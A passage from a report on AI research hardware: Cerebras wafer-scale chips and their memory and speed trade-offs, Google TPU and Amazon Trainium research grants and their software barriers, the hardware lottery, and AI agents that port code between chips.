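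The hardware disadvantage would be severe. Tom's Hardware puts the training version of the chip, the 950DT, at 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 quadrillion. On those figures, a 128-chip Huawei system can do about as much calculation as seven Rubin chips. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the related 950PR in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American chip production after adjusting for quality. DeepSeek's software can reduce the calculation each token needs, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can copy most of them.

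## Cerebras: a wafer-sized chip and the outside groups that have used it

DeepSeek had to design its models around slow links between chips. Cerebras, a Californian company, tries to avoid those links by building a single chip about the size of a dinner plate. Researchers can train a model on this chip without dividing it among many chips, which should suit groups with few engineers. The chip also generates text much faster than a GPU, so AI research agents could finish their work sooner.

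### A whole wafer as one processor

Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut them apart. Data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Cerebras' founders argue in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the company's stock-market launch, that communication is the main limit on AI, so the traffic should stay on one piece of silicon. Cerebras therefore leaves the wafer uncut. Each wafer has a grid of 84 identical blocks, connected by wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

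Every wafer has some faults, which would normally ruin a chip this large. Cerebras avoids this by making its cores (the processors that do the arithmetic) tiny and printing more than it needs. It uses 900,000 of the 970,000 cores on each wafer and changes the upper layers of wiring for each batch to bypass the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers are usable.

A GPU keeps most of a model in separate memory chips next to the processor. Cerebras puts the memory on the wafer itself, where it takes up half the area. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* explains that each core can reach its own share of the memory within one clock cycle. This memory, called SRAM, is extremely fast but bulky, so a whole wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes in its separate memory chips.

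Cerebras (2026) announced its current machine, the CS-4, in August. It contains three wafers of the same design as the one in the older CS-3, but they run at twice the clock speed.

| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Memory on the wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 21.6 million GB | 43.2 million GB |
| Link to the outside, per second | 150 GB | 300 GB |
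| Advertised calculation speed, operations per second | 125 quadrillion | 250 quadrillion |

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of competing chips, points out that the last row's figure of 125 quadrillion operations a second applies only to sparse calculations, in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Xie and colleagues worked out that Cerebras assumes it can skip seven operations in every eight. For ordinary calculations, the CS-3's wafer manages about 15.6 quadrillion a second, roughly as many as 16 of Nvidia's H100s. They compare one wafer with 16 newer Nvidia GPUs, which cost about $1 million and together can do more arithmetic. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* had already found that the previous wafer did less arithmetic per watt and per square millimetre than the leading GPUs.

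The wafer's advantage is therefore in memory speed, and how much that helps depends on the job.

### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses, so for a single user

$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A model with 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 16 GB. TweakTown's *Cerebras WSE-3 wafer-scale AI chip* reports that the CS-3 wafer has 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which implies about 3,000 GB a second for the H100. At that speed, the H100 takes 5.3 milliseconds to read the model, which it has to do for each token, so it can generate at most about 190 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic for each token, at two operations per parameter, takes about 0.016 milliseconds, so the GPU's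 processors spend over 99% of their time waiting for data.

For each token, the CS-3's wafer takes about 0.7 millionths of a second to read the model and about 1 millionth to do the arithmetic. The two times are nearly balanced, and in theory the wafer could generate almost a million tokens a second.

Actual speeds are in the thousands of tokens per second. Each token has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the cores have to exchange results, which probably explains most of the gap between these speeds and what the memory bandwidth alone would allow. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) note in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that Cerebras advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU but only up to 30 times the speed for each user.

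GPUs close much of the gap in total output by serving many people at once. If 330 users share the H100 in the example, it uses each parameter it reads for all 330 answers. The arithmetic then takes about as long as the reading. Each user still gets at most 190 tokens a second, but the GPU produces over 60,000 in total. That total would be lower after accounting for the memory needed to store each user's text. A lab can use GPUs to produce a lot of text cheaply, but it has a reason to pay for a wafer if it wants each answer quickly.

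### When one wafer is too small

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, more than three wafers can hold. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras split Llama 3 70B across four wafers. Each wafer holds some of the layers and passes a small set of intermediate results to the next. Fetching the model from external storage as needed would be far too slow, because moving 140 GB through the CS-3's external link takes almost a second and would have to be repeated for every token.

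DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 800 GB and need 19 wafers, before the machine has stored any text. Xie and colleagues estimated in August that V4-Pro would need about 20 wafers to handle texts of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at a time. Those 40 wafers would cost over $20 million and use a megawatt.

Splitting a model across wafers also weakens the case for using them. A row of 20 wafers needs at least 20 batches of requests in progress to keep them all busy, and each batch needs memory for its stored keys and values. For one text of 100,000 tokens, the keys and values of Llama 3.1 405B would not fit on a whole wafer, while those of DeepSeek's V3 take up about a sixth of one. The software that DeepSeek wrote to cope with weak Nvidia chips therefore also eases the shortage of memory, the main one on Cerebras' machines. Xie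 and colleagues calculate that V4-Pro needs a similar arrangement of wafers to Llama 3.1 405B, though it is about four times as large.

### Training without dividing the model

Training can use the slow outside link because each parameter is applied to many tokens each time it is sent. *Jais 2* (2026) describes this method, called weight streaming, which was used to train a family of Arabic language models on Cerebras machines. A separate memory unit stores the model and sends the parameters of one layer to every wafer. Each wafer applies them to its own portion of the text and sends back corrections. A network adds the corrections together, and the memory unit uses the total to update the parameters.

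For the 8-billion-parameter model on a CS-3, one transfer over the link takes 16 GB ÷ 150 GB per second, or about 0.1 seconds. A training step needs roughly three transfers: one to process the text, one to calculate the corrections and one to send them back. If the wafer handles a million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes about 3 seconds, and the link is idle most of the time. With 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic and the transfers take about equally long, and with fewer tokens the cores have to wait for the link.

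Researchers benefit because every wafer runs the same program on different text. A large GPU cluster usually also has to divide a model's layers, and even single calculations, among chips, as DeepSeek did when it spread V3's experts over several machines. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of how to order training text, reports that Cerebras jobs sped up in proportion to the number of machines, up to 64, and that the cluster could add or remove machines during a run.

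Cerebras claims that a model the size of GPT-3 takes 565 lines of code on its machines and about 20,000 on GPUs, and Sacra's investor profile *Cerebras Systems* repeats the comparison. The GPU figure includes published code that a new group could reuse. AI agents can also write much of the code, but OpenAI's figures suggest that they struggle with large shared systems, so a simpler program may still save a small group a lot of debugging.

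A system with enough memory to store a huge model can still be too slow to train it. Cerebras (2024) advertises that a CS-3 with enough external memory can train models of up to 24 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size would take about 7×10^28 FLOP if it used all its parameters on every token. Sixty-four CS-3s running at 40% of their ordinary peak speed would need more than 5,000 years to do that much computation.

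### Which parts of an experiment get faster

Weight streaming and fast text generation help at different stages of research.

| Stage | Weight streaming | Fast text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | No effect | An agent reads and reasons faster |
| Writing the program | Less code for large models | An agent writes and corrects it faster |
| Small trial | No effect if the model fits on one GPU | No effect on the training |
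| Large trial | Less setting up and debugging, but the same amount of arithmetic | No effect on the training |
| Testing the trained model | Little effect | Faster if the model runs on the wafers |
| People checking the result | No effect | No effect |

Each trial in Karpathy's autoresearch loop is a five-minute training run. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 tokens between trials. At 100 tokens a second, the writing takes a minute, and the loop completes 10 trials an hour. At 2,000 tokens a second, the writing takes three seconds, and the loop completes almost 12. The gain is small because training still takes up most of the hour.

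If the agent is instead trying to make a piece of code run faster, as AlphaEvolve does, each test might take five seconds. Fast generation then cuts the whole cycle from 65 seconds to 8, so the agent can make eight times as many attempts. Fast generation is most useful for research with quick tests, which also needs the fewest chips for experiments.

A single agent working 20 times as fast can use the result of each attempt in the next one, which 20 copies working side by side can't do. Copies also tend to have the same ideas, as Lambert pointed out. The CES formula would count both the faster agent and the extra copies as more research effort, but the faster agent probably wastes less of it. It may also add to the queue of results waiting for a person to check.

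Reinforcement learning could gain more from the wafers than ordinary training, because the model has to generate a huge number of attempts. But the model's parameters keep changing, so the lab would have to keep copying new versions onto the wafers. *Jais 2* lists the work its team did on Cerebras clusters, from the main training to later fine-tuning, and excludes GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The slow link is one possible reason, because a machine that streams a model's parameters from outside is well suited to reading long batches of text but very badly suited to generating text one token at a time.

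### Research on Cerebras machines

Cerebras itself trained some of the first language models on these machines. In 2023 it published Cerebras-GPT, seven open models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 16 CS-2s, the generation before the CS-3. The models followed the Chinchilla rule, and their loss fell predictably with size. Later that year Cerebras and the Opentensor Foundation released BTLM, an open model with 3 billion parameters that performed about as well as many models with 7 billion.

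The first Jais models, for Arabic and English, also appeared in 2023. Cerebras made them with G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and MBZUAI, an AI university there. Cerebras employees co-authored all three projects. The results are good evidence that the machines can train useful models, but weaker evidence that a group could do this without Cerebras's help.

The Jais project has continued with *Jais 2*, which used up to 64 CS-2s in Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, two clusters that Cerebras built with G42. *Beyond Random Sampling* used Condor Galaxy 2 to train models on text in different orders, for example with the easier pages first. It found that this speeds up early training and works well as a warm-up before the usual random order. Outside groups can look for software improvements of this kind because the search needs many separate runs but no very large one. For the same reason, ordinary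 GPUs could have done these runs.

These clusters are large for a university but small for a frontier lab. *Beyond Random Sampling* lists Condor Galaxy 2 at 4 exaFLOPs, or 4,000 quadrillion operations a second. But TechInsights puts a CS-2 at 7.5 quadrillion ordinary 16-bit operations a second, or 480 quadrillion for the cluster's 64 machines. At 40% of the lower speed, the cluster could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in six days, but the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take about 19 months. Groups with this much hardware can check whether an improvement found on a tiny model still works on a much larger one, but not whether it works at frontier scale.

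US national laboratories mostly use the machines for science. Cerebras describes the Department of Energy's laboratories as among its first customers. It highlights its work with Argonne National Laboratory on the genetics of the Covid virus, which won a Gordon Bell Special Prize in 2022. Public money paid for much of that research, and Cerebras staff took part. The project also trained its models on Nvidia supercomputers, so the prize does not show that the wafers were necessary. In their letter, the founders acknowledge that a few customers in supercomputing and the life sciences saw the machines' potential during this period, but most of the market did not.

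Some research is about the chip itself. *MeshRT* (2026) presents software for running language models on wafers with little delay. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) is about multiplying tables of numbers that are mostly zeros. Researchers can program the CS-3 in PyTorch, the usual language-model toolkit, or write low-level code in Cerebras' own language, CSL. PyTorch on the CS-3 only partly supports these tables, because it stores every zero and adds a second table showing where the zeros are. The researchers therefore wrote their own programs in CSL.

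That is awkward for a company whose headline speed assumes that seven eighths of the work is multiplication by zero. It also shows that the promise of simple code doesn't extend to every model. A group that trains a standard Transformer can use what Cerebras has already written, but one that invents a new kind of layer may have to write low-level code for an unfamiliar chip. A group hoping to find the next improvement as large as the Transformer would want to test such new designs, and Nvidia's much larger stock of shared software is an advantage here.

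We still don't know how much time the simpler training code saves. The best test would have similar teams train the same model on GPUs and on wafers, and count the working days, including those spent on faults. None of the projects above was designed to make this comparison.

### Who gets the machines now

Until recently, most of Cerebras's revenue came from Abu Dhabi. The company had revenue of $510 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1* reports that MBZUAI supplied 62% of it and G42 another 24%. All other customers together spent about $70 million. MBZUAI counts as an outside group in the sense that it isn't one of the largest AI labs, but few universities could spend over $300 million in a year on one supplier's machines.

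OpenAI has since become far more important. In December 2025 it committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for running models, to arrive between 2026 and 2028, with an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts. Cerebras (2026) values the deal without that option at more than $20 billion. If all 750 megawatts went to CS-4s, at the 125–135 kilowatts per machine that Xie and colleagues report, OpenAI could use about 17,000 wafers, compared with 64 in each Condor Galaxy cluster used for Jais 2.

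OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity without interest. OpenAI also received the right to buy 33 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, though it can buy most of them only as Cerebras delivers capacity. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could own as much as 12% of Cerebras. If the agreement ends for almost any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately. Cerebras therefore has strong reasons to serve OpenAI before anyone else.

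A partnership with Amazon, announced in March 2026, could bring Cerebras's hardware to smaller customers. Amazon's Trainium chips will process each prompt and Cerebras's CS-3s will generate the answer. This division makes sense because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so that step depends mostly on arithmetic, in which the wafer has no particular advantage. Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* reports that Amazon's Bedrock service should offer the combination in early 2027. Cerebras has since announced a similar arrangement with Nvidia, whose GB300 machines process the prompts. Cerebras's own cloud already uses AMD processors for this step.

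Demand is well ahead of supply. Cerebras told analysts in November that it lacked the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast, OpenAI's faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German report on the same results, adds that the OpenAI contract was behind schedule because data centres weren't ready. Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* reports that Cerebras has secured about 700 megawatts of data centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. That is slightly less than it must supply to OpenAI alone by the end of 2028, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon are also waiting for capacity.

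Cerebras has money to build more, having raised $6.4 billion when it went public in May. It expects revenue of $940–960 million for 2026. Its outstanding orders, mostly from OpenAI, were worth $26.1 billion at the end of September, about 27 times that revenue. It still had an operating loss of $33 million in the third quarter by its own preferred measure. Before the November results, its shares were 47% below their launch price, partly because investors had become wary of the cost of AI infrastructure.

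A group without a large budget can realistically rent text generation but not whole machines. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 and its supporting computer cost $450,000. In August 2025, Cerebras offered developers a free key to use gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, at 3,000 tokens a second. That would be enough to try the fast agent loops described above. But prices for new cloud business have risen in 2026, and Cerebras expected its cloud revenue to stay flat in the fourth quarter because it had no more capacity to sell.

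Researchers who want time on Cerebras machines for training have to rely on partners such as MBZUAI or the national laboratories. Cerebras and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum to explore pilot programmes and joint research on AI "co-scientists", but it does not guarantee anyone a particular amount of computing.

### How the speed claims hold up

Cerebras has put its speed advantage over other hardware at up to 15 times in its stock-market filing, more than 20 times in Amazon's announcement of the partnership, and up to 30 times for the CS-4. The last figure comes from gpt-oss-120B, which the CS-4 runs at more than 4,400 tokens a second for each user, implying about 150 on a GPU.

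Independent evidence broadly supports the claim that the machines are much faster. Cerebras reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at close to 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. Xie and colleagues expect about 4,000 tokens a second from a CS-4 on frontier models and 2,000 from a CS-3, compared with about 100 from a Blackwell GPU serving a reasonable number of people. The 4,000 figure is a forecast. SemiAnalysis's founder gave a favourable quotation for the CS-4 announcement, although the firm's articles criticise the design at length.

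The advantage seems to be smaller for the largest models. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times as fast as usual. OpenAI's first product on the wafers, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was a much smaller model. According to SemiAnalysis, it was a version of gpt-oss-120B trained on the outputs of the full GPT-5.3-Codex, which is more than ten times as large. Running the same model 14 times as fast is clearly useful for an agent, but an agent that gets its speed from a weaker model may only make its mistakes sooner. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed through poor judgement and had plenty of time left. GPUs may also catch up somewhat, because Nvidia's new TileRT software lets them trade total output for speed per user.

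The claims about energy are harder to accept. Cerebras advertises up to ten times as much output per watt from the CS-4 as from the CS-3. Xie and colleagues judge the hardware itself to be slightly more efficient at best, since each wafer does twice the work on almost twice the power. The rest would have to come from other changes, such as using GPUs to process the prompts, which Cerebras expects to raise output per megawatt up to fivefold. That gain comes from combining GPUs with the wafers, and much of it could apply to the CS-3 as well.

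Memory will be the hardest limit to remove. The first three generations of wafer held 18, 40 and 44 GB, and the CS-4 stays at 44 GB because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking as chipmaking improves. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to stack denser memory on top of the wafer, but not until the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4.

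For now, long texts take a lot of computing resources to process, and research agents produce many of them as they read papers, code and logs. SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras' public service accepted in May. It also expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras' wafers, instead of the full million tokens.

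The choice of models is narrow for the same reason. In May the largest model in regular public service was gpt-oss-120B. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B, possibly because they cost too much to run, and had never offered DeepSeek V3 to the public. In June it added Kimi K2.6 as a trial for business customers. The model an outside group uses in its experiments may no longer be available on the service a year later, which makes the work harder to repeat.

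## Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and other chips offered to researchers

Few outside groups can get training time on a Cerebras machine, but Google and Amazon lend researchers accelerators for free. Google's chip is the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it designed for its own AI work and also rents out through its cloud. Amazon's is Trainium. The loans also help the companies, because a chip becomes more useful as more people write software for it.

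### What Google lends, and on what terms

Google began its programme in 2017, offering researchers the use of 1,000 TPUs in *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*. It later renamed the programme the TPU Research Cloud. *TPU Research Cloud*, the programme's home page, puts the pool at more than 1,000 devices, which is small by the standards of a large lab.

According to Google's *FAQ*, anyone can apply, and successful applicants get some TPUs for a limited time. They still pay for storage and for the small ordinary computers that control the TPUs. In return, they agree to publish their research, for example as papers or open code, and to send Google detailed feedback.

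The FAQ gives no standard size for a grant. On Google's developer forum, a reply in a thread started by wok1909 mentions up to 50 v4 chips for one month. *tpu-trc-quickstart*, a guide for new recipients by lijiajie-git, also gives 30 days as the usual length. It is unclear how open the programme is now. One application form, Google's *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, no longer accepts responses, but the FAQ still includes an invitation to sign up, and lijiajie-git last updated the guide's instructions in June 2026.

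### From GPT-J to Marin

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, used the programme to train GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and released it in 2021. Other people then adapted GPT-J on borrowed TPUs. In Google's *Researcher Spotlight*, two researchers describe a French version that beat GPT-3 on some French tasks, and a Canadian school pupil describes a version that writes Python code.

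The same page includes more fundamental research. Yang Song, then a student at Stanford, calls the programme "absolutely critical" to the development of score-based generative models, a method that became important in image generators. Ruiqi Zhong at Berkeley asked whether larger language models are better on every example. Two models of the same size can disagree on 8% of examples just because they started from different random numbers, so Zhong trained each size of model 10 times and adapted each copy to the task five times. Larger models were worse on 1–4% of examples. Google chose these accounts, so we can't infer from them what a typical grant produces.

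Recent papers that used these chips include *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies an alternative to generating text one token at a time, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which studies how to get more from a limited supply of text. The second paper is part of Marin, an open project that started at Stanford and has trained much larger models than most recipients of chip access could. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin's 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on 14 of 19 tests.

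The team then trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 6.4 trillion tokens. The TPU Research Cloud supplied the compute, according to the acknowledgements in FriendliAI's *marin 32b base*. Marin reports that its model scored higher on average than OLMo 2 32B, previously the best model with fully open code and data, and about the same as Google's Gemma 3 27B. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B scored higher than Marin's model.

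The team began with four groups of spare TPUs that Google could take back at any time. When spare capacity ran short, the team dropped to three groups and had to change the amount of text in each training step to make it divisible by three. Soon afterwards it moved to a reserved group of 1,024 v4 chips, about 20 times the forum's figure for a grant.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had a worse problem. Its loss kept jumping, which had not happened in the 8-billion-parameter model or in a trial run with 70 billion parameters. After 80,000 steps, none of the team's fixes held. The team tried Muon, the training method from the GPT-2 speed contest, without fully retuning it, and that failed too. They then added QK-Norm, which keeps the numbers in part of the network within a steady range. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the jumps stopped. Marin needed a large run to discover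 the problem, as one would expect if hardware limits AI self-improvement, but other researchers had already published the solution.

The team also discarded a final stage of training, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens and about 2×10^23 FLOP, because of two mistakes unrelated to the chips. The data included questions from a mathematics test, and the shuffling program had mixed the text badly. The leaked questions apparently lowered the model's score on that test because they were in a different format.

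### How much research one grant buys

Google lists the peak speed of a v4 chip as 275 trillion operations a second. If a group gets 50 chips for 30 days and uses 40% of their peak speed, it has

$$50\times(2.75\times10^{14})\times(2.59\times10^{6})\times0.4\approx1.4\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

where the third number is the seconds in 30 days. The 40% is realistic for a well-tuned program. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that Google's software reached up to 52% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Newcomers would probably do worse, especially since Google can take back many of the chips at short notice.

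The largest American labs don't publish the training compute of their current models. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, imply between 1.2×10^26 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP at the same 40% utilization. If the largest runs have since grown at the usual rate of four- to fivefold a year, a run today would use at least 1.5×10^27 FLOP. A grant would then supply at most about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train a frontier model.

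| Training run | FLOP | Compared with one grant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the GPT-2 speed contest, early 2025 | 5×10^17 | 26,000 runs per grant |
| Karpathy's GPT-2 run | 4.3×10^19 | 330 runs per grant |
| Largest run in the study of growing Transformers | 1.2×10^21 | 12 runs per grant |
| GPT-J | 1.5×10^22 | about one grant |
| DeepSeek's larger trial of 8-bit training | 1.3×10^23 | 9 grants |
| Marin 32B | 1.2×10^24 | 90 grants |
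| DeepSeek V4-Pro, main training | 9.7×10^24 | 700 grants |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.7×10^26 | 9,000–40,000 grants |
| Frontier model today, from the trend | at least 1.5×10^27 | at least 100,000 grants |

A grant is enough to train two models with nearly 8 billion parameters each, one with a new idea and one without, under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Both would be about 60 times as large as the models in the speed contest. A group could also test the idea at five or six smaller sizes to see whether its advantage grows with model size. A grant also suits studies like Zhong's, which need many repeats of a modest run.

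Before it committed to 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek ran trials that required two of the runs in the table. A grant is far too small for those trials. It would also have been too small to reveal the fault in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, which became unmanageable after 2.7 trillion tokens.

### Amazon's credits and public programmes

Amazon's programme, Build on Trainium, offers larger awards but is more selective. Amazon invested $110 million in it for university-led research. According to Data Phoenix, partner universities can receive up to $11 million each in credits, and other researchers can apply for up to $500,000. Amazon also built a cluster of 40,000 Trainium chips that researchers can reserve time on.

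At the price per FLOP of Karpathy's GPT-2 run, $500,000 would buy about 3×10^23 FLOP, as much compute as 20 of the Google grants above. The largest university award would cover about two thirds of the compute for the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, if the university spent all of it on one run. Trainium's actual prices and speeds could change both estimates considerably. Even so, a well-funded university could repeat Marin's 32-billion-parameter run several times.

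Amazon's terms resemble Google's. CIO Dive reports that researchers will publish papers and that Amazon will ask them to release their code in open-source libraries. The code is valuable to Amazon because Trainium has much less public software than Nvidia's GPUs. Julian Togelius of New York University welcomed the programme and advised academics to use it for work that large companies avoid, such as ideas too narrow or experimental to sell to investors, according to NYU's *Amazon Puts $110M Into Academic Generative AI Research*.

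Public programmes have less reason to favour one company's chip. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. American researchers can submit proposals for time on government supercomputers or for cloud credits donated by companies. Much of this hardware is from Nvidia, so researchers can often run their existing code.

Three start-ups that once offered researchers alternative chips have become less promising for training. SoftBank bought the British chipmaker Graphcore in 2024. SambaNova shifted its focus from training models to running finished ones in 2025. Groq had always concentrated on running models, and in December 2025 it licensed its technology to Nvidia, which also hired its founder. Argonne National Laboratory has kept machines from all three companies in a test facility for scientists, but a university that wrote its training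 software for one of these chips would have taken a large risk.

### Why borrowed chips go unused

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which was developed alongside CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* reports that Nvidia's engineers spent years making PyTorch fast on their chips, while Google's staff mostly used a different toolkit, JAX. Researchers who received TPUs therefore had to rewrite their PyTorch programs in JAX or use TorchXLA, which translates PyTorch for TPUs.

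*Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* (Tong and Zheng, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the second option. The two researchers trained models for images and text on borrowed chips. They chose TorchXLA because a rewrite would have taken months, but adapting an existing program still took weeks, which would take up most of a 30-day grant.

Much of Tong and Zheng's trouble came from TorchXLA, which compiles the whole calculation in advance for inputs of a fixed size. It recompiles whenever the size changes, which can take minutes. Some of their examples had no images and others had several, so TorchXLA recompiled for almost every batch. They fixed this by adding blank images until every example had the same number, and the time per training step fell from minutes to milliseconds.

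Other faults were harder to notice. PyTorch's standard attention function crashed without a useful error message. One routine for setting a model's starting values should have produced numbers with a typical size of about 0.03, but sometimes produced numbers in the billions. Ordinary commands for inserting image data into text made every chip collect a full copy of the data and run out of memory. Tong and Zheng wrote replacements for these functions, which a group with Nvidia GPUs would not have needed to do.

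Hidden differences like these also make results hard to reproduce. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* that Google's older toolkit TensorFlow and a library for JAX use different default settings for the same standard layers, so a translation that looks faithful can train a slightly different model. If a published improvement then fails on TPUs, a small group may not know whether the idea or the translation is at fault.

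New designs are harder still. Each NeuronCore, one of several processing units on a Trainium chip, includes eight small general-purpose cores that could handle unusual calculations. But Amazon's official tools don't let researchers add their own operations to those cores on Trainium 2 or 3. He and Cong (2026), in *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity*, had to work out how Amazon's software loads its programs, edit the compiled files to insert their own code, and correct the counters that signal to one part of the chip that another has finished. Few researchers who just want to test a new layer would do this.

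In *Student researcher blocked*, an undergraduate in Bangladesh describes receiving a TPU grant to research how a language model works inside, but being unable to start the machines because Google's billing check required an international credit card. The TPUs went unused while the student waited for a decision on separate cloud credits.

Google and Amazon have removed some of the software barrier. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch directly on TPUs. According to Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU*, it executes operations one at a time by default, so existing programs should not need restructuring. In one popular library, moving a model to a TPU now takes a single setting, according to Help Net Security. UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips* reports that Amazon had introduced a similar tool for Trainium a day earlier. Tong and Zheng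 wrote nine months before these releases, so some of the problems they described may be gone, though researchers will still need to compile their programs for the best speed.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software people already have, even if a rival idea is just as good. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers knew the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only after people found that GPUs, which Nvidia had built for video games, were good at the arithmetic they require. Hooker also warned that more specialised chips would make it more expensive to try ideas that don't suit them.

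One way to test this is to look for ideas that did badly on GPUs and then succeeded on another chip. TPUs are a poor place to look because they are built to multiply large tables of numbers, which GPUs also do well and Transformers need. Score-based generation spread to image generators that run on GPUs, so Song's group seems to have benefited more from free computing than from anything special about TPUs. Jonathan Frankle's group at MIT used the programme to study networks with most of their connections removed. Removing connections brings little benefit on standard chips, which are designed for full tables, and these networks have not displaced ordinary dense models.

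TPUs can narrow the range of designs researchers try. If a program reserves room for five images in every example and most examples contain only one, most of the work on images is wasted. Researchers using TPUs therefore have a reason to avoid designs whose calculations change with each input.

A better candidate is Engram, a memory that DeepSeek built into its V4.1-Flash model. For each token, it uses the last few tokens to calculate addresses in a huge table, then looks up the numbers stored there. This involves scattered memory reads and exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, which suit Trainium's small cores better than its matrix engine. Custom code by He and Cong made the table lookup up to five times as fast, but the whole Engram calculation only 1.14 times as fast. An earlier version of Engram ran 5.9 times as fast for 32 tokens and 1.15 times as fast for 1,024 on a GPU combined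 with two reprogrammable chips. DeepSeek had already released a model with Engram, so the idea didn't need unusual hardware to succeed.

None of these cases involves an idea that failed on GPUs and then worked on another chip. Such ideas would be hard to find, though, because researchers seldom publish ideas that ran too slowly to test. The evidence for the software half of Hooker's argument is stronger. Tong and Zheng stayed with PyTorch because nearly all the models and training recipes they wanted to build on were written in it, and that choice determined how they used their TPUs for two years.

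### Agents that move code between chips

If AI agents can translate code for these chips, more researchers could use the ones that already exist. Tong and Zheng found that language models were good at administrative work, such as writing scripts that restart TPUs after Google takes them back, but poor at using TorchXLA. Because TorchXLA looks almost identical to ordinary PyTorch, the models kept writing code that would run well on a GPU but very poorly on a TPU.

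Agents do much better when they can test their code on the chip. In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and their Amazon colleagues (2026) asked models to write kernels for Trainium, which are small programs that each carry out one calculation, such as an attention layer, directly on the chip. With a single attempt and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct code for 6% of 150 tasks. When it could compile the code, check the output against the right answer and try again up to ten times, it succeeded on 77%. In a typical session, a compiler error shows the agent that a command it used doesn't exist, and the agent finds the right one and then corrects the dimensions of its arrays.

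The low score without tools reflects how little Trainium code there is to learn from. The high score shows that a capable model can make up for this with quick experiments that need very little hardware. All 150 tasks took about 20 hours on Amazon's machines, or eight minutes each. But if a new model needed ten kernels and each had a 77% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would work less than 8% of the time. A person would have to repair two or three. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure speed, which matters because a correct kernel doesn't help much if it leaves most of the chip idle.

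Google has evidence from larger programs. Nikolov and colleagues built a system in which one agent plans the move from TensorFlow to JAX, another divides the plan into manageable pieces, and a third writes and tests the code. For two of YouTube's models, they compared the time experts had needed to do the work by hand with the time needed to check and repair the agents' version:

| Model | By hand | With agents | Speed-up |
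|---|---|---|---|
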